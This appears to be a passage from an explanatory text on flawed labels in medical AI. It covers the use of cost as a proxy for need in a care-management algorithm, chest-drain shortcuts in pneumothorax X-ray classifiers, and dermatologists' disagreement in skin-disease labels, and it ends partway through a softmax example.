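Avoidable cost may have the opposite problem. People who cannot easily see a doctor may be hospitalised for illnesses that earlier treatment would have controlled, so poor access can raise their avoidable cost. In the hospital's data, Black patients made fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.3 a year compared with 4.9) and more emergency visits (0.35 compared with 0.19). A model trained on avoidable cost might rank people with poor access above equally ill people with good access. The hospital might want this if extra appointments help those patients most, but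 it is a different aim from ranking patients by illness.

Every replacement label therefore needs its own check. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), which shares two authors with the 2019 study, is a guide to such checks. It recommends starting from the decision that the model will inform and writing down the ideal target, which is what the model should predict, beside the actual label. The developer then compares the groups of interest, among patients with similar scores, on several measures of the ideal target. Laboratory values are useful because a blood sugar reading depends less on a doctor's judgement than a diagnosis does. But the playbook notes that these measures have gaps too, since hospitals do not test people who never come in.

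It also lists other labels with the same weakness. Models that predict missed appointments usually count every absence, including those of patients who had no way to get there. If a clinic uses the predictions to double-book, the patients who already find it hardest to attend could get the worst service. For knee arthritis, the usual label is the damage a radiologist sees on an X-ray, which can miss causes of pain that are more common in underserved groups.

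*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) tests AEquity, a method that compares candidate labels by how readily a model can learn each one for each group. The paper compares total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions using only 1,024 patients, 3% of the data available, and reports that this was enough to identify the least biased of the three. A hospital could run such a test before training a full model. However, a label can be equally easy to learn for two groups and still understate one group's needs, so the test does not replace a comparison with blood tests or other measures of health.

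*Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) presents a method for estimating the size of the error in a label. It uses additional measurements that should reflect the true quantity but not the error. One test used data from Oregon, which had chosen people by lottery for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The label was hospital spending, and the additional measurements were five indicators of physical and mental health. Two simpler methods greatly overestimated the error. If the method works more widely, developers could correct a label instead of replacing it. But the estimate will be wrong if poor access to care distorts the health indicators as well as spending.

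### When cost is the right label

An insurer that wants to know next year's bills should predict cost. It needs to set aside $9,000 for patient A and $6,000 for patient B. If it budgeted according to need, it would set aside $20,000 and spend only $15,000. Poor access to care makes cost a bad measure of need, but it also affects the bills, so a model that left it out would predict them less accurately.

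Governments also use cost predictions to decide how much to pay health plans. Rode and Leida mention private Medicare plans, Medicaid plans and the transfers between insurers under the Affordable Care Act. The case for using cost is weaker here because the payment can affect future care. A plan that receives $6,000 for patient B has little money to improve B's access, so B's spending may stay low and appear to confirm the prediction. Paying by need would give the plan more money but would not ensure that the plan spent it on B.

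Optum defended its model on similar grounds. UnitedHealth told the Star Tribune that the study had confirmed the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". That is true and a fair defence of the model as a cost predictor, but it does not justify using the score to decide who needs extra care. In a statement quoted by Healthcare Finance News, Optum called both the hospital's use of the model and the researchers' conclusions misleading, saying that cost was only one of many factors meant to guide the choice of patients. But at the hospital in the study, a high enough score qualified a patient automatically.

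### The developer's response and later practice

The developer was more cooperative in private. When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted it after finishing their analysis, it repeated the work on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients with commercial insurance, and found the same problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores.

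The researchers and the developer then kept the inputs and the training method but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. Since little else had changed, this is strong evidence that the label caused most of the gap, though weaker evidence that the new scores were right. According to NIHCM's *Can We Improve Racial Equity When Targeting Care Management Programs?*, a summary by the foundation that funded the study, the health part of the index was the predicted number of chronic illnesses. The new label was therefore partly the same quantity that the researchers used to measure the bias, and both left out illnesses that no doctor had recorded. The reduction was also measured only in the scores, so it does not show how many more patients received help or whether their health improved.

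On 25 October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the model did not discriminate or to stop using it, the Star Tribune reported. Arcadia, a competing health data company, used the study to promote a different approach, a score that combines predicted cost with predictions of avoidable emergency visits and unplanned hospital admissions.

Change across the industry was slower. In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, his written testimony to the US Senate, Obermeyer (2024) said that many of the biased models his team had studied were still in use, and that many developers still claimed their cost models predicted "health risks" or "health needs". He proposed that public insurance programmes refuse to pay for models sold in this way and test each model's accuracy on independent data, both overall and for different groups.

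By then, the federal agency that runs Medicare had told private Medicare insurers to make sure an algorithm would not create or worsen bias before they used it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *As AI adoption in healthcare grows, Senate lawmakers weigh regulation, payment approaches*. Whether insurers find bias depends on what they check. The 2019 model would have passed a test of whether it predicted cost equally well for Black and white patients. To find the illness gap, an insurer would have to compare the scores with something other than cost, which was the model's label.

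## Chest X-ray models and the chest drains hidden in a label

Obermeyer and colleagues could compare Black and white patients because the hospital had recorded each patient's race. A developer can't make that comparison for groups that nobody has recorded. In a popular collection of chest X-rays, the label "pneumothorax" covered both patients already treated and patients still waiting for treatment. Models trained on the collection did well on the treated patients and much worse on the untreated ones, who most needed to be found.

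A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The tube is easy to see on an X-ray, but radiologists often miss a small pneumothorax.

### Labels extracted from radiologists' reports

The collection, ChestX-ray14, comes from the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and contains 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. Software produced its labels from radiologists' routine reports. *ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) describes the method for the first version, which covered eight diseases instead of 14. Two programs searched each report for disease names. Grammatical rules then removed any disease the radiologist had ruled out or only suspected. In the phrase "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural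 effusion", for example, the rules had to apply "clear of" to all three conditions.

Wang and colleagues had no correct labels for their own reports, so they tested the software on another collection that people had annotated. When the software reported a pneumothorax, it was right 90% of the time, and it found 82% of those the annotators had marked, but only 22 of the test reports had that annotation. The test also compared the labels with what radiologists had written, which is not always what the image shows.

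For *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), the radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner looked at 50 images for each label and accepted the label if it was at all plausible. He agreed with 74% of the labels for fluid around the lungs and 70% of those for an enlarged heart, where the text-based test had given 93% and 100%. Radiologists leave out findings that the patient's doctor already knows about, and sometimes write only that nothing has changed. For *Assessment of the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks in Labeling Noise*, three doctors each judged 100 of the NIH labels and accepted between 65% and 84% of them.

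The pneumothorax labels looked better, with 90% correct. But about 80% of the images with this label showed a chest drain, and in many of those the lung no longer looked collapsed. Among the images without a drain, only 60% of the labels were correct. If 80% of the 50 images had drains, the 60% figure is based on about ten images.

Some of the reports did mention drains. Wang and colleagues print an example that notes a chest tube and no pneumothorax, for which the software recorded only the label "infiltration". The list of labels didn't include chest tubes, so that information was lost when the software turned the report into ground truth.

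### Accuracy with and without a drain

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) measured how this affected a copy of CheXNet, a well-known neural network trained on ChestX-ray14. They used the AUC, which here is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random image labelled pneumothorax than to a random image without that label.

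The overall AUC was 0.87, close to the published result for CheXNet. When Oakden-Rayner looked through the model's errors, he noticed that many of the cases it missed had no drain. He then marked which pneumothorax images in the test set showed a drain. The AUC was 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

An invented example shows how a good overall result can hide this. Suppose that 80% of patients with a pneumothorax have drains, and that the model finds 95% of them but only 50% of the rest. Its overall sensitivity, the share of all cases that it finds, is

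0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%

A hospital might buy the model because of the 86%. But if the hospital uses it to flag new patients before anyone has treated them, none of them will have a drain, and the model will miss half the cases.

The 2020 paper reports that 80% of the pneumothorax images in its test set had drains, but its own results suggest fewer. If the researchers compared both subgroups with the same negative images, the overall AUC must be the average of the two subgroup AUCs, weighted by subgroup size. That average would be 0.91 if 80% of the images had drains, whereas a share of about 60% gives the reported 0.87. Later hand-made drain labels also suggest a share below 80%. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) reports drains in 1,692 of the 2,665 pneumothorax images in the collection's official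 test set, or 63%. The untreated subgroup was therefore probably larger than the 2020 paper says.

A more serious problem is that wrong labels could have produced much of the gap. Suppose that only 60% of the pneumothorax labels without drains are correct, as in Oakden-Rayner's small sample. A perfect model would rank the correct ones above every negative image, but could do no better than chance on the other 40%, which really are negative. Its AUC would be

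0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80

which is hardly better than the 0.77 that the model achieved. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues name poor labels as one likely cause of the gap, along with the visibility of the drains and the subtlety of small pneumothoraces. Their AUCs alone do not show how much each contributed, or that the model was looking at the drains at all.

### Other subgroups in the same study

The researchers call the general problem hidden stratification, meaning that a label covers unrecognised subgroups on which a model performs differently. To test possible causes under controlled conditions, they used CIFAR-100, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in 20 broad classes, each made up of five narrower ones. They trained a network to predict only the broad classes, then measured its accuracy on the narrower ones. In some broad classes, accuracy on the worst subgroup was more than 30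 percentage points lower than on the class as a whole.

When the researchers removed three quarters of the dolphins from the training data, accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, but accuracy on all marine mammals fell only from 69% to 65%. Wrong labels had a similar effect. When the researchers gave a quarter of the mountain pictures a random wrong label, accuracy fell by 17 points on mountains and by 5 points on their broad class.

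Two medical data sets showed the same pattern. A model that detected hip fractures had an AUC of 0.994 and found 98% of all fractures, but only 90% of the 38 subtle ones. Another model sorted X-rays of arms and hands into normal and abnormal. Its AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images with metal implants and 0.76 for images with worn joints. Implants were the rarest of the labelled abnormalities, so the number of examples cannot explain these results. Metal is very bright on an X-ray, whereas joint wear is subtle, and the original labels had marked only 60% of the worn joints as abnormal.

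### Shortcuts in newer and larger models

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the data but is not what the developer wants the model to detect. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, provide better evidence that models use chest drains as shortcuts. They tested eight large pretrained image models, six of which had been trained on medical images. They used the SIIM-ACR data set, which marks the area of each pneumothorax, so the labels do not depend only on a report.

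In the study, 1,753 of 2,379 images with a pneumothorax showed a tube, compared with 266 of 2,379 images without a pneumothorax. A rule based only on this shortcut would find 74% of the pneumothoraces and correctly clear 89% of the other images, giving an AUC of 0.81.

Li and colleagues first kept the pretrained models fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top of each. The best had an AUC of 0.964 on the whole data set. Among the smallest quarter of the pneumothoraces, a model called MedImageInsight found 96.7% of those with a tube, but none of the eight models did better than random guessing on those without one. When the researchers trained the whole networks further, sensitivity on the small pneumothoraces without a tube rose to 72% for MedImageInsight but only 58.6% for Ark+, the best model overall. Size is unlikely to explain the difference between images with and without a tube,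 since all these pneumothoraces were small.

Models can also learn to associate drains with pneumothorax without any pneumothorax labels. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models that had learned to match medical images with text. Images were classified by whether they matched the name of the disease better than the phrase "No Findings". Five of the six models did better when the pneumothorax patients had drains. CXR-CLIP was the exception, but it was no better than chance at detecting pneumothorax in another test in the same study.

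Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller gap in one of the six models, MedCLIP, after training a simple classifier on it. The AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. But the overall AUC was 0.839, above the weighted average of the two (0.830), so the researchers must have compared each subgroup with its own negative images. When the patients with and without a pneumothorax all have drains, detecting a drain does not help to tell them apart. This comparison can therefore give a small gap even if the model relies heavily on drains.

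External tests of CheXNet agree with the 2020 study. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* found that the model performed poorly on pneumothoraces of every size when there was no chest tube, and notably better when there was one.

Not every model has this weakness. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification*, a study that the medical AI company Harrison.ai presents on its website, reports an AUC of 0.981 for simple pneumothorax. The model did about as well in every subgroup tested as it did overall. The researchers counted a difference of more than 0.05 as clinically significant. The company has an interest in this result, but more thorough training data could plausibly prevent the problem.

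### Finding a subgroup that nobody has named

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to find hidden subgroups. In the first, experts list the subgroups that might matter and label them in the test set. This gives a clear measurement for each subgroup, and a professional body could agree on a standard list. But it is slow and misses any subgroup the experts did not think of. A new treatment that leaves a new kind of mark on the image can also make the list outdated.

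Error review starts from the model's mistakes, so reviewers don't need a list of subgroups in advance. It worked for the chest drains because a radiologist recognised what the missed cases had in common. A rare subgroup might produce only two or three errors, too few for a reviewer to notice a pattern, even if those errors are the most dangerous.

Clustering can automate part of this work. The researchers used a standard program to sort the pneumothorax images into between two and five clusters, grouping images that the network represented with similar lists of numbers. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in a cluster where the model made many errors, and in 84% of the images in a cluster where it made few. A doctor shown these two sets would probably spot the difference quickly. The method failed on the arm and hand X-rays because the two clusters had almost the same share of images with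 implants (29% and 26%) and with worn joints (12% and 8%).

Clustering can only separate cases that the network's internal description distinguishes. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) therefore uses descriptions from a separate, non-medical model to look for subgroups in a classifier for enlarged hearts. The classifier was 87% accurate but found only 47% of the enlarged hearts. Grouping patients by recorded details, such as demographics, had shown only slight differences.

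*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) tests another automatic method on five data sets. On CheXpert, a large chest X-ray collection from Stanford, the method selected a fifth of the images as the riskiest, and one model had misclassified 57% of them. The exact selection changed when the researchers retrained the model, but it still contained more errors than average.

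These methods need correct labels to count errors, so a cluster with a high error rate may be full of wrong labels. A search through many clusters will also find some where the model does badly by chance. A person still has to look at the images, decide what they share and check the finding on new data.

### Training for the worst group

Once developers know the subgroups, they can change what training tries to achieve. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so a large subgroup counts for more than a small one. The worst-group objective instead minimises the largest average loss in any group:

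choose f in F to minimise max_g (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here g is one of the known groups and n_g is the number of training examples in it. The X-rays would fall into four groups, because patients with and without a pneumothorax can each have a drain or not.

Suppose that two models differ only in their losses on the pneumothorax images, 80% of which have drains (again an invented example):

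| | Loss with a drain | Loss without a drain | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| Model B | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

Ordinary training selects model A because its average loss is lower. Model B is better under the worst-group objective because it is much better at recognising untreated patients, though slightly worse at recognising treated ones.

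Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that this method does not work by itself for large networks. Such a network can fit every training example perfectly, so the loss is close to zero in every group and can barely fall further. The poor results appear only on new examples from the weaker groups. They therefore limited how closely the network fit the training data, for instance by stopping training early. With these limits, the method raised accuracy in the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high.

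The objective also requires a group label for every training example, and it protects only the groups those labels identify. If nobody had noticed the drains, all the pneumothorax images would form one group. That group's loss would be 0.18 for model A and 0.21 for model B, and worst-group training would select model A, as ordinary training does.

Other methods need fewer group labels. Just Train Twice trains a model once, finds the examples it got wrong and gives them more weight in a second round. This can help an unnamed subgroup, but mislabelled images get extra weight too, and the images without drains seem to have many wrong labels. Deep Feature Reweighting retrains only the last layer of a trained network on a small set with equal numbers from each group, so someone must still name the groups. *Addressing Hidden Stratification* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) proposed a framework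 for subgroups unknown in advance. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the groups on which models fail do not always match the patient details developers have.

### Removing the drains or correcting for them

A simpler fix is to leave out the images with drains. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* did this and also marked where each pneumothorax was, so that the model had to learn its location. The model's AUC was above 0.94. In a collection like ChestX-ray14, excluding these images would remove most of the positive examples. A model trained without images of drains may also be unreliable for patients who have a drain and whose lung collapses again.

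Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, kept the drains and tried to correct for them. In their training data, 75% of the patients with a pneumothorax had drains and 75% of the others did not. They made one test set that followed this pattern completely and another that reversed it, so that only the patients without a pneumothorax had drains. The AUCs for a standard network trained on CheXpert images were:

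| Method | Usual pattern | Reversed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.995 | 0.23 |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Penalty for features that reveal the drain | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Ordinary training, then recalibration by group | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The AUC of 0.23 is the clearest evidence that a model can rely on drains. In about three out of four pairs, the network gave a higher score to a patient who had a drain but no pneumothorax than to one with an untreated pneumothorax. Random errors in the disease labels would only push the AUC towards 0.5, so they cannot explain a result this far below it.

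Recalibration changes the scores after training. Suppose that 75% of patients with drains have a pneumothorax, compared with 25% of patients without drains. The network learns these rates and raises or lowers its scores accordingly. To adjust both groups to a common rate of 50%, a developer divides the odds by three for patients with drains and multiplies them by three for the others. A score of 60% for a patient with a drain then becomes 33%, and a score of 40% for a patient without one becomes 67%, so the second patient now ranks higher. Kina and Petersen used a more flexible version of this correction. The improvement shows that the network had learned something about the disease itself, but the drain had outweighed it in the original scores.

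The method also worked on large pretrained models that the researchers left unchanged. For MedImageInsight, the AUC on the reversed pattern rose from 0.64 to 0.89, but the AUC on the usual pattern fell from 0.90 to 0.73, which suggests the method overcorrected. The full test set had only 100 images. Another classifier had supplied most of the drain labels for CheXpert, and the researchers kept only the images it was most certain about. The drains in these images may have been unusually obvious, which would make the shortcut stronger than in ordinary practice.

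Recalibration by group works only if the hospital knows whether each new patient has a drain. Staff usually know this, but a program that receives only the image needs a drain detector. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) trained one on NEATX, the set of hand-made drain labels for ChestX-ray14. It found every drain in the held-out test images and had an accuracy of 97.1%. But NEATX covers only images labelled pneumothorax, so this test gives little evidence of how well the detector finds drains in other patients. For patients without a pneumothorax, Pedersen and colleagues used drain labels from a similar detector. They checked five of these images by eye and found that the detector had missed a drain in three.

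## Skin disease classifiers, disagreeing experts and unlisted diseases

A photograph of a skin lesion can stay unclear however many experts look at it, unlike the unlabelled chest drains, which were obvious when a radiologist looked at the X-rays again. Developers of skin disease classifiers usually ask several dermatologists about each case, then keep a single answer from a fixed list of diseases. The label doesn't show whether the experts disagreed, and a disease that isn't on the list has no label.

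### Six dermatologists and one label

*Evaluating medical AI systems in dermatology under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) studied this disagreement in data that Google had used for an earlier classifier. The data cover 16,225 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii, with up to three photographs of each. At least three dermatologists labelled every case, and they could name several conditions and rate their confidence in each. Dermatologists use confidence ratings differently, so the researchers kept only the order of the conditions, sometimes with ties. Doctors call this ranked list a differential diagnosis.

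For one case, six dermatologists gave these lists. The last two columns show how much weight each list gives to two of the conditions.

| Dermatologist | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Haemangioma | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pyogenic granuloma | haemangioma | melanoma | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | angiokeratoma | atypical mole | | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | haemangioma | mole, melanoma or bruising | | 1 | 1/6 |
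| 4 | haemangioma, melanoma or skin tag | | | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 5 | melanoma | | | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | haemangioma | melanoma | mole | 1 | 1/2 |
| Total | | | | 2.83 | 2.33 |

The weights come from a rule called inverse rank normalisation. A first choice gets a weight of 1, a second choice 1/2 and a third choice 1/3, and tied conditions share the weight of their place. The condition with the highest total becomes the label. In this case the label is haemangioma, a usually harmless growth of blood vessels, with 33% of the total weight. Melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, has 27%.

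The label doesn't show that five of the six dermatologists thought melanoma was possible, while only four named haemangioma. It also depends on how the rule weights lists of different lengths. A dermatologist who ranks three conditions contributes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83 units of weight, but the fifth dermatologist, who named only melanoma, contributed 1. If every list had the same total weight, melanoma would win by 1.90 to 1.82, and the same six opinions would change this patient's ground truth from a blood vessel growth to a cancer.

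### Accuracy when the label is uncertain

Stutz and colleagues distinguish two sources of uncertainty in a diagnosis. Inherent uncertainty arises when the photographs contain too little information to settle the diagnosis. Annotation uncertainty comes from the experts and how they work, including mistakes, bias or an awkward labelling tool. More experts or better training can reduce annotation uncertainty but cannot supply information missing from the photographs. When two dermatologists informally reviewed some of the most disputed cases, they attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images and only a little to mistakes.

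Instead of choosing one label, the researchers estimate a plausibility λ for each condition, with all the plausibilities adding up to 1. They assume that a dermatologist makes a list by drawing conditions one at a time, without repeats, with chances in proportion to their plausibilities. The chance of a list that starts with condition a and continues with condition b is then

λₐ × λ_b / (1 − λₐ)

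Suppose the plausibilities are 0.5 for haemangioma, 0.3 for melanoma and 0.2 for a mole. The chance of a list with haemangioma first and melanoma second is 0.5 × 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.3. If a list has ties, the method adds up the chances of every order that fits. It then works backwards from the real lists and draws 1,000 sets of plausibilities that could have produced them. The label is secure if the same condition comes top in every draw, but not if the top condition keeps switching between haemangioma and melanoma.

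A classifier's uncertainty-adjusted accuracy is its average score over these draws. In the example case, two classifiers each offered three possible diagnoses. Both included haemangioma, so ordinary scoring would count both as correct, but only one also included melanoma. That classifier's diagnoses contained the top condition in every draw, while the other's contained it in 70% of draws.

The test set had 1,939 cases, and in at least a quarter of them the label was clearly uncertain. The researchers also sorted the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk, because the advice a patient needs depends largely on the risk. This helped only partly, because the risk level was still less than 99% certain in 38% of cases, compared with 59% for the top condition. That makes it hard to say which cases to include in a figure such as "accuracy on high-risk patients".

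Ordinary scoring generally overestimated performance. For one classifier, the share of cases in which its three answers included the top condition varied by up to 4 percentage points between the best and worst draws. The classifiers did much worse when they had to match the top two or three conditions exactly. This stricter test also changed which classifier performed best.

The range is only four points, despite so many insecure labels, partly because accuracy is averaged over 1,939 cases. But the method also assumes that dermatologists judge cases independently, so it does not allow for mistakes that many of them share. The size of the adjustment depends on a setting for how far to trust the dermatologists, which the researchers chose and did not measure. They recommend reporting accuracy for a range of settings rather than a single corrected figure.

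Uncertain labels also affect methods for estimating a model's uncertainty. One such method, conformal prediction, gives a set of possible diagnoses and aims to include the right one at a chosen rate. In *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Stutz et al. (2023) used labels decided by vote to aim for a rate of 72%. The sets fell short of that target by 10% on average when the researchers compared them with what the experts had written.

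*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that if the labels are uncertain enough, accuracy may not distinguish an expert from a random labeller. Suppose two diseases look identical in photographs and are equally common. An expert who knows everything about both will be right half the time, the same as someone who tosses a coin. If one of the diseases accounts for 90% of such cases, the expert can score 90%, while the person tossing a coin still scores 50%. A developer who averages accuracy over clear and unclear cases could therefore conclude that a good model is mediocre, or that a mediocre one is as good as a doctor.

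### Agreement beyond chance

The usual measure of agreement between two experts is Cohen's kappa, introduced in 1960. It corrects for the fact that two people who rarely diagnose melanoma will agree on most lesions by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which they agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if their answers were unrelated. Suppose that two dermatologists look at 100 lesions. Each diagnoses 10 melanomas, but they choose the same lesion only four times. They also agree that 84 lesions are harmless, so pₒ is 0.88. By chance they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 of the lesions, so

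κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33

An agreement rate of 88% sounds high, but it is only a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

Kappa measures agreement, not correctness. If both dermatologists had found the same 10 melanomas and missed the same 10 others, their kappa would be 1. Kappa also takes only one answer per expert, so applying it to the ranked lists that Stutz and colleagues analysed would mean discarding everything below each expert's first choice.

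### Estimating each expert's error rate

A majority vote treats every expert as equally reliable. Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 that estimates reliability from the labels themselves. It has to solve two problems at once, because the true labels would reveal how often each expert is wrong, and the error rates would help to work out the true labels. The method alternates between them:

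1. Make a first guess at the true label of each case, for instance by majority vote.
2. Compare each expert's answers with these guesses to estimate how often that expert gives each answer when a given label is true.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability of each possible true label.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

In the third step, the probability that case i has the true label j is proportional to

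p(j) × Πᵣ p(answer of expert r | true label j)

where p(j) is how common the label is and the product runs over the experts. Suppose that melanomas and harmless lesions are equally common, that one dermatologist is right 90% of the time and that two others are right 60% of the time. The reliable one diagnoses melanoma and the other two disagree. The product is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 for melanoma and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 for a harmless lesion, so the probability of melanoma is 0.144/0.180, or 80%. A majority vote would have called the lesion harmless.

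The multiplication is valid only if the experts make their mistakes independently. Suppose three dermatologists learned from the same textbook, which doesn't describe a pale form of melanoma, and all three call it harmless. A fourth recognises it. The method will probably label these lesions harmless and estimate that the fourth dermatologist often mistakes harmless lesions for melanoma. It may then give less weight to the fourth dermatologist's labels, including on other cases. Kappa would not reveal the mistake either, since the three who are wrong agree with one another.

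Finding an error that all the doctors share requires evidence from outside the group, such as a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a piece of the lesion under a microscope. But doctors usually biopsy only lesions they find suspicious, so they may never biopsy a melanoma that they all consider harmless.

### Images that both networks and dermatologists got wrong

Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, looked for cases that are hard for both AI and experts. They trained 25 networks of five designs on ISIC 2019, a public collection of magnified skin images. All five designs misclassified the same images far more often than would be expected if errors were random. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, then diagnosed 190 of these difficult images and 80 that all the networks had classified correctly.

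The dermatologists' majority diagnosis had a kappa of 0.61 with the recorded labels on the easy images and 0.08, hardly better than chance, on the difficult ones. These figures exclude cases without a majority and answers of "Other", which the dermatologists could give when they were unsure.

The researchers chose the difficult images by the networks' errors, so some may have wrong labels, as with the clusters of chest X-rays. In those cases, a dermatologist who contradicted the label may have been right, although the title suggests that the dermatologists and the networks were wrong. But the dermatologists also agreed with one another less on the difficult images, which wrong labels alone should not cause. Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two experts, fell from 0.46 on the easy images to 0.28 on the difficult ones. At least some of the images therefore seem to be unclear, and the dermatologists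 found 18 of the 270 too blurred or poor to diagnose easily. The kappas cannot show how many of the remaining failures came from ambiguity and how many from wrong labels.

### Conclusions without the working practice

Even a label that every expert agrees on records only the experts' conclusion. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, call this "know-what" and contrast it with "know-how", the practical skill experts use to reach a conclusion and deal with doubt. From January to November 2019 they observed how a large US hospital evaluated five AI tools for radiology. The study included 23 managers, most of them practising radiologists. All five tools had scored well against labels from qualified experts, but none met expectations when the hospital tried them.

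One of the tools read mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. It marked any abnormal areas in a single image and classified each as malignant or benign. Radiologists doing the same job combine many sources of medical information, and they can ask for more imaging or a biopsy when they are unsure. Another tool estimated the age of a child's bones from an X-ray of the hand. Radiologists do this by finding the closest match in an atlas of images, but they use different atlases, and the same radiologist may give a different answer on another day. Further tests can do little to settle which estimate is right, so a developer has nothing better to use than the experts' opinions. For mammograms, a developer could in principle use biopsy results instead.

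The managers eventually attributed the disappointing results to uncertain labels and missing know-how. That fits the tools' design, but the study followed one hospital and did not test this explanation against alternatives. Different scanners or patients could also have lowered the tools' accuracy. The tools also date from 2019, and a newer system might use a patient's history and earlier scans, which would give it some of the information the radiologists used.

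The dermatologists who labelled Google's photographs were in a similar position to the tools. In a clinic, they would have asked the patient more questions or ordered a test to shorten the list of possible diagnoses, but in the labelling task their first list was final.

### Whether to keep the disagreement

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that developers should keep these differences. She works on language, where several answers can be right at once. She writes that a single ground truth makes sense for "Does this image contain a bird?" but often not for "Is this comment toxic?" She prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that only one side can be right. Removing the disputed examples wastes data and can make a model worse.

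Plank asks researchers to publish every annotator's answers, and to test models against the full spread of answers as well as against the most common one. One way to do this is with cross-entropy:

−Σₖ qₖ ln pₖ

where qₖ is the share of experts who chose label k and pₖ is the model's probability for it. Lower is better. If 60% of experts say "haemangioma" and 40% say "melanoma", a model that gives the same percentages scores 0.67, while one that is 99% sure of haemangioma scores 1.85. Measured against the majority label alone, the scores would be 0.51 and 0.01, and the overconfident model would look much better.

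*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) aimed to compare each dermatologist, and each general-purpose AI model, with the other dermatologists who had seen the same case. It used a public collection called SCIN, which did not keep the dermatologists' individual answers in a usable form. In 318 cases, three dermatologists had all judged the photographs clear enough to diagnose, but the researchers had to reconstruct which diagnoses belonged to which dermatologist, and this worked for only 78 cases. Those 78 had more diagnoses per case and less confident dermatologists than the other 240, so the results may not apply to ordinary cases.

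The objection to Plank's view is that a doctor has to decide whether to do a biopsy, and the lesion in the photograph has one correct diagnosis, whatever six dermatologists wrote about it. This makes skin disease different from toxic comments. Dermatologists usually disagree because they are uncertain, and seldom because several diagnoses are equally correct.

That is a reason to choose one action, but not to reduce the record to one label beforehand. Suppose that missing a melanoma is 50 times as bad as taking a needless biopsy. A biopsy is then worthwhile if the chance p of melanoma satisfies 50p > 1 − p, so if p is above about 2%. In the case of the six dermatologists, melanoma had 27% of the weight. This weight isn't a true probability, but even a probability a tenth as large would justify a biopsy. A doctor who saw only the label "haemangioma" might have sent the patient home.

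Plank concedes that it is difficult to tell real variation from mistakes. Keeping every answer also keeps the careless ones, and when all the experts make the same mistake, there is no variation to keep. But disagreement can also be informative. In *What Can We Learn from Inter-Annotator Variability in Skin Lesion Segmentation?*, Abhishek, Hamarneh and Kawahara (2025) study lesions that people outline differently. Some lesions have no clear edge, which is often a sign of cancer, and a developer who averages the outlines into one neat border removes that sign.

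### A disease that is not on the list

A classifier can choose only from the diseases its developers listed. It calculates a score zₖ for each one, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = e^zₖ / Σⱼ e^zⱼ

Suppose that the list contains eczema, psoriasis and acne, and that a photograph gets scores of 2, 0 and 0. Since e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, the probability of eczema is

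7.39 / (7.39 + 1 + 1) ≈ 0.79

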